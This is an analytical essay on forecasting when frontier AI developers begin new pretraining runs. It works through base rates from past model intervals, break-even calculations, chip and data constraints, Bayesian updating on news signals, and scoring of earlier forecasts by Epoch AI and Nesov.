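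Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the data it had collected. It also started reinforcement learning without showing the model any examples of reasoning. Microsoft AI reports that the model is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. This is good evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier without distilling from another model. It is weaker evidence that distillation would have made the model worse, because testing that would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without distillation.

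Microsoft AI did inherit one thing, OpenAI's o200k tokenizer. Its own tokenizers had given somewhat better results, but o200k was easier to use with Microsoft's existing tools. An outsider who noticed that the two companies' models split text identically might have wrongly suspected that they shared weights. The decision also shows that existing tools can limit the choices of a developer even when it trains a model from scratch.

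MAI-Thinking-1 is the first model from what Microsoft AI calls a "hill-climbing machine", a process in which each accepted design change becomes part of the baseline for testing the next. A company that builds such a process probably intends to train more base models.

### How a chip shortage stretches the interval

Moonshot has used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, but US export rules may now cut off its access to them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

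The break-even rule gives a similar answer. In the earlier example with a transferable share of 0.8, the wait doubles from 9 months to 18 if the budget stops growing, and rises to 25 months if the budget also falls by half. With half the chips, a three-month run also takes six months.

But Moonshot was talking about major releases. If these include K2.5, which came six months after K2 and reused its weights, new bases are already further apart than releases. A developer short of chips may also use more of its releases to extend an old base, so the time between new bases could more than double.

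### Dated restarts outside OpenAI

The table lists the clearest cases since late 2024. Apart from MAI-Base-1 and Anthropic's next model, the dates are for a release or publication, so pretraining began months earlier.

| New base model | Date | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's technical report |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot's technical report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google's model card |
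| Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Inferred from its size class and lower loss |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Inferred from the new network and 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's paper |
| MAI-Base-1 | Trained in 2026, judging by its data | Stated in Microsoft AI's technical report |
| Kimi K3 | By September 2026 | Guessed from Magic's efficiency estimate |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Guessed from a lower loss than a larger model |
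| Gemini 4 | By October 2026 | Guessed from the name and reported performance |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining from January 2027 at the earliest | Announced by Amodei |

If the guesses are right, Google DeepMind released new base models at most 11 months apart, Moonshot at most 14, and DeepSeek about 18. These intervals are probably longer than the time between training runs, because a run that failed or produced only an internal model has no release date. For example, Microsoft AI's earlier base model, with 23 billion active parameters, is known only because the company mentioned it in its report.

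## Making a forecast

A forecaster can combine past intervals, growth rates and public signs by working through them in order:

1. Decide whether the question is about the start of pretraining, its end or the release, and how large a run has to be to count.
2. Take a base rate from the intervals between earlier base models.
3. Use the growth of budgets and efficiency to work out when a restart would begin to pay.
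4. Check that the developer has enough chips and text.
5. Update the probability on public signs.

Forecasting questions that depend on a product name are risky. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. Someone who used the name "GPT-5" for OpenAI's next very large run could have predicted the run correctly and still gotten the question wrong. A question about "a pretraining run from random weights using at least 10²⁶ FLOP" avoids this problem, although it is harder to settle.

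### The base rate and the runs nobody sees

OpenAI's intervals between new base models were about 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 9 to GPT-4.5, 14 to GPT-5.5 and 4 to GPT-6 Astra, assuming that the last two had new bases. Google DeepMind's latest interval was at most 11 months, Moonshot's at most 14 and DeepSeek's about 18. These seven intervals average at most about 12 months.

They are intervals between successes, so they overstate the time between attempts. Suppose a developer starts a run every T months and each has a probability q of leading to a release. On average it needs 1/q attempts per release, so outsiders see an interval of

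T/q

If a developer's observed releases average 12 months apart, it starts a training run every 8 months when two thirds of its runs succeed, and every 6 months when half do. Nobody outside the companies knows q, the share of runs that succeed. But gw believes that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, so its attempts were probably more frequent than its releases.

One hidden training run can greatly change the observed gaps between runs. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, outsiders would have seen one gap of 23 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 instead of gaps of 9 and 14 months.

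Even evaluators with privileged access can't complete the public record of training runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish its pretraining losses. That would reveal more unreleased models, but probably not runs abandoned halfway.

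Forecasts of when a run will start need the correction for unseen runs. Forecasts of the next release can use the observed intervals unchanged, because they already include the time lost to failures. The average also leaves out the unfinished intervals of companies that keep extending an old base model or give up on frontier models, which biases it in the opposite direction, making it too short.

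### A worked example

Suppose a developer began pretraining its last base model in September 2025, finished in December 2025, and released the model in March 2026. It is now December 2026, the developer has released no new base model since, and we want to forecast whether it has started pretraining another. If it has, and the new model also takes six months from the start of pretraining to release, customers will get it by about June 2027.

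Nine months have passed since the last release, so only the past intervals longer than that (11, 14, 14, 14 and 18 months) are relevant. If training starts are spaced like releases, the developer has already begun its next run in four of these five cases, those where the interval is 15 months or less. Five cases are very few, so a common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to give 5/7, or 71%.

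The next step is the break-even date, when a restart becomes worth more than further training of the old base. The clock starts in September 2025, because that is when the developer fixed the old recipe. In the central case, budget and efficiency each grow 3x a year and the transferable share, β, is 0.8. The table changes one input at a time and gives the break-even date in months after September 2025:

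| Input changed | Range | No switching costs | Switching uses up 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Central case | 9 | 13 |
| Budget growth a year | 5x to 2x | 7 to 11 | 10 to 15 |
| Efficiency growth a year | 6x to 2x | 7 to 11 | 10 to 15 |
| β | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4 to 13 | 5 to never |

The budget range allows for developers that do better or worse than the industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so a company growing faster than that needs a rising share of the supply.

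β moves the date most. Without switching costs, its range covers about nine months, compared with about four for each growth rate. It is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The nearest published figure is Ivanov's 52% (with an interval of 35% to 75%) for the pace of open-weight progress at equal log-perplexity, but that mostly reflects post-training and isn't a measurement of β. More work on the growth rates would therefore do little to narrow this forecast.

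Combining the low, central and high values of all three inputs gives 27 combinations. With a 10% switching cost, 15 of them (56%) put the break-even date within 15 months, so a restart would already be worthwhile. This share isn't the probability of a restart, because the combinations aren't equally likely and a developer loses little by waiting a few months past the break-even date. It is still a reason to go below 71%, as is the lack of intervals from companies that never restarted. Unseen runs are a reason to go higher. A starting probability of 60% seems reasonable, though 50% or 70% could also be defended.

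A shortage of chips or data could still make the run impossible. If the old run used 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute budget grows 3x a year, a run starting 15 months later can use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips running at 40% of their nominal speed, that takes about 130,000 H100s for three months. If the developer could spare only 60,000, the same run would take six and a half months, and the release would slip from June to September or October.

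At 150 training tokens per parameter, the run would need 100 trillion tokens. A developer with 50 trillion could train on its corpus twice with little loss in performance, or train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. We assume this developer has enough chips and text, so the estimate stays at 60%.

### Updating on two signs

The forecast is easiest to update as odds. A 60% probability that the run has started is odds of 1.5 to 1. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by each sign's likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears when a run has started divided by how often it appears when none has. The ratios here are illustrative, since nobody has enough confirmed cases to estimate them.

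First, a newspaper cites unnamed employees who say the company is pretraining a new base model. If such a story would appear 40% of the time when there is a pretraining run and 10% of the time when there isn't, its likelihood ratio is 4. Then the company closes another product and blames a shortage of chips. Reinforcement learning or customer demand would also lead to this fairly often without a pretraining run, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

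| Evidence counted so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate and growth rates | | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Newspaper story about pretraining | 4 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Closure of another product | 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A second site repeats the newspaper story, counted again by mistake | 4 | 36 to 1 | 97% |

The last row is wrong because the second site has no information of its own. The ratio should measure how much more likely its article is if there is a run than if there isn't, given that the newspaper story already exists. If the site repeats 80% of such stories whether or not they are true, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the probability should stay at 90%. Counting the story twice cuts the remaining doubt from 10% to less than 3%. If the site had its own source inside the company, the ratio should be above 1, but probably still below 4, because the two sources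 may have heard the same rumour.

Repetition of this kind is hard to spot. For example, gw calls OpenAI's two years of failed pretraining basically common knowledge, but the link for that claim goes to a single SemiAnalysis article. Someone who counted the article, gw's comment and other people's agreement as three pieces of evidence would be much too confident. Counting the two signs in the example separately would be the same mistake if the newspaper based its story on the product closure.

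Failing to find a sign is also evidence. If the forecaster had looked for a story about pretraining and found none, the ratio would have been 60% divided by 90%, or 0.67. The odds would have fallen from 1.5:1 to 1:1, and the probability from 60% to 50%. People tend to skip this step, so their forecasts drift upwards as rumours accumulate.

The final 90% also depends on the starting estimate. With the same two signs, a forecaster who started at 40% would finish at 80%, and one who started at 75% would finish at 95%. The 90% is the probability that a run has started, and the probability of a release is lower. If one run in four fails or produces a model that stays inside the company, the chance that this run leads to a product is about 68%, before allowing for delays.

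### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take far more compute to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Its reasons were the limits on scaling up reinforcement learning and the many chips that OpenAI planned to add. It said that a shortage of good data or of reinforcement learning problems could hold back training compute. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, not experiments, and wasn't sure whether to count a larger model's compute when that model writes training data for a smaller one.

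OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, so the forecast remains unscored. Most of the indirect evidence favours the forecast. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Latent.Space's launch-day review, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. But GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-6 Astra, so prices from different hardware generations are a poor guide.

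Pretraining loss doesn't settle the forecast either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fit to OpenAI's losses predicts a loss of about 0.81 for a model released in September 2026, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Under the scaling-law assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's models, that improvement takes 2 to 20 times as much effective compute. If efficiency grew 3x a year, it would have supplied about 5x in the 18 months between the two releases. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining could therefore have used 0.4 to 4 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's. The plot of loss against training FLOP that Raschka has asked for would resolve most of this uncertainty.

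Reinforcement learning makes the forecast more likely to be right, because its compute counts towards the final run and has grown quickly. Anthropic's recent record makes it less likely, since most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used only slightly less training compute than Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A strong new model no longer has to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast has perhaps an 80% chance of being right.

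Epoch AI gave no probability, which makes its forecast hard to grade even if OpenAI publishes GPT-6's compute. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Reading "probably" as 70% would give a score of 0.09 if GPT-6 used more compute and 0.49 if it used less, compared with 0.25 in either case for a forecast of 50%.

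A correct forecast about total training compute wouldn't show that OpenAI had trained a larger base model. OpenAI could have passed GPT-4.5's total by adding reinforcement learning to a base model that took less compute to train.

### Nesov's forecasts

In 2026 Vladimir Nesov described pretraining at the leading companies as a roughly annual effort. The 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 fit this fairly well, as do the intervals at Google DeepMind and Moonshot. OpenAI's pace later in 2026 doesn't fit, because gw estimates only five or six months between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2. But Nesov allowed for a series of runs within each annual effort, perhaps producing models of several sizes, so two new bases in one year don't clearly contradict the claim. That makes the claim too vague to score as a forecast, though it is still usable as a base rate.

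Aaron Scher's interval of two to six months is closer to OpenAI's recent pace but was much too short for 2024 and 2025. However, Scher was working out how often retraining would be worthwhile, and did not predict that companies would do it that often.

After GPT-5.5 came out, Nesov also wrote that OpenAI might train a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. Nesov thought OpenAI could then sell it at a price such as $10 and $50, once it had enough of Nvidia's newer rack-sized servers, and use it to replace the GPT-5.5 series, which might have reached GPT-5.7 by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, after the older series had reached GPT-5.6.

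The predicted price and timing were very close, but the forecast was about size, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose by 4 points, which would be a modest gain for a much larger base model. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, but that could have come from post-training.

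The higher price may also have another cause. Latent.Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", meaning that it sends each token through some of the same layers more than once. Looping adds arithmetic per token without adding weights, so a looped model can cost more to run than its size suggests. It is a good sign of a new base, since a developer would most naturally include it from the start, but it weakens the inference from price to size. Nesov's "might" also can't be graded without a probability. The timing and price count as a success, and the size remains unknown.

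### Questions that someone could settle

Forecasting questions about the start of a run are hard to settle, because the only people who know the date work for the developer. A question about compute could rely on Epoch AI's public database, which covers more than 3,700 models. One example is "Will the database list an OpenAI model released in 2027 with an estimated training compute above 10²⁷ FLOP?" The question also needs a rule for missing estimates, because otherwise a large run that OpenAI kept secret would count the same as no run.

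It may be better to ask whether the developer will release a model trained from scratch by a fixed date. The question could resolve as "yes" if the developer releases a model by then and states that it pretrained the model from random weights, or if a named judge finds that likely from the tokenizer, network design and published losses. The forecaster can then subtract the expected lag to estimate when training started. In the worked example, a release in June 2027 would imply a start in about December 2026. A lag of four to nine months would put the start between September 2026 and February 2027.
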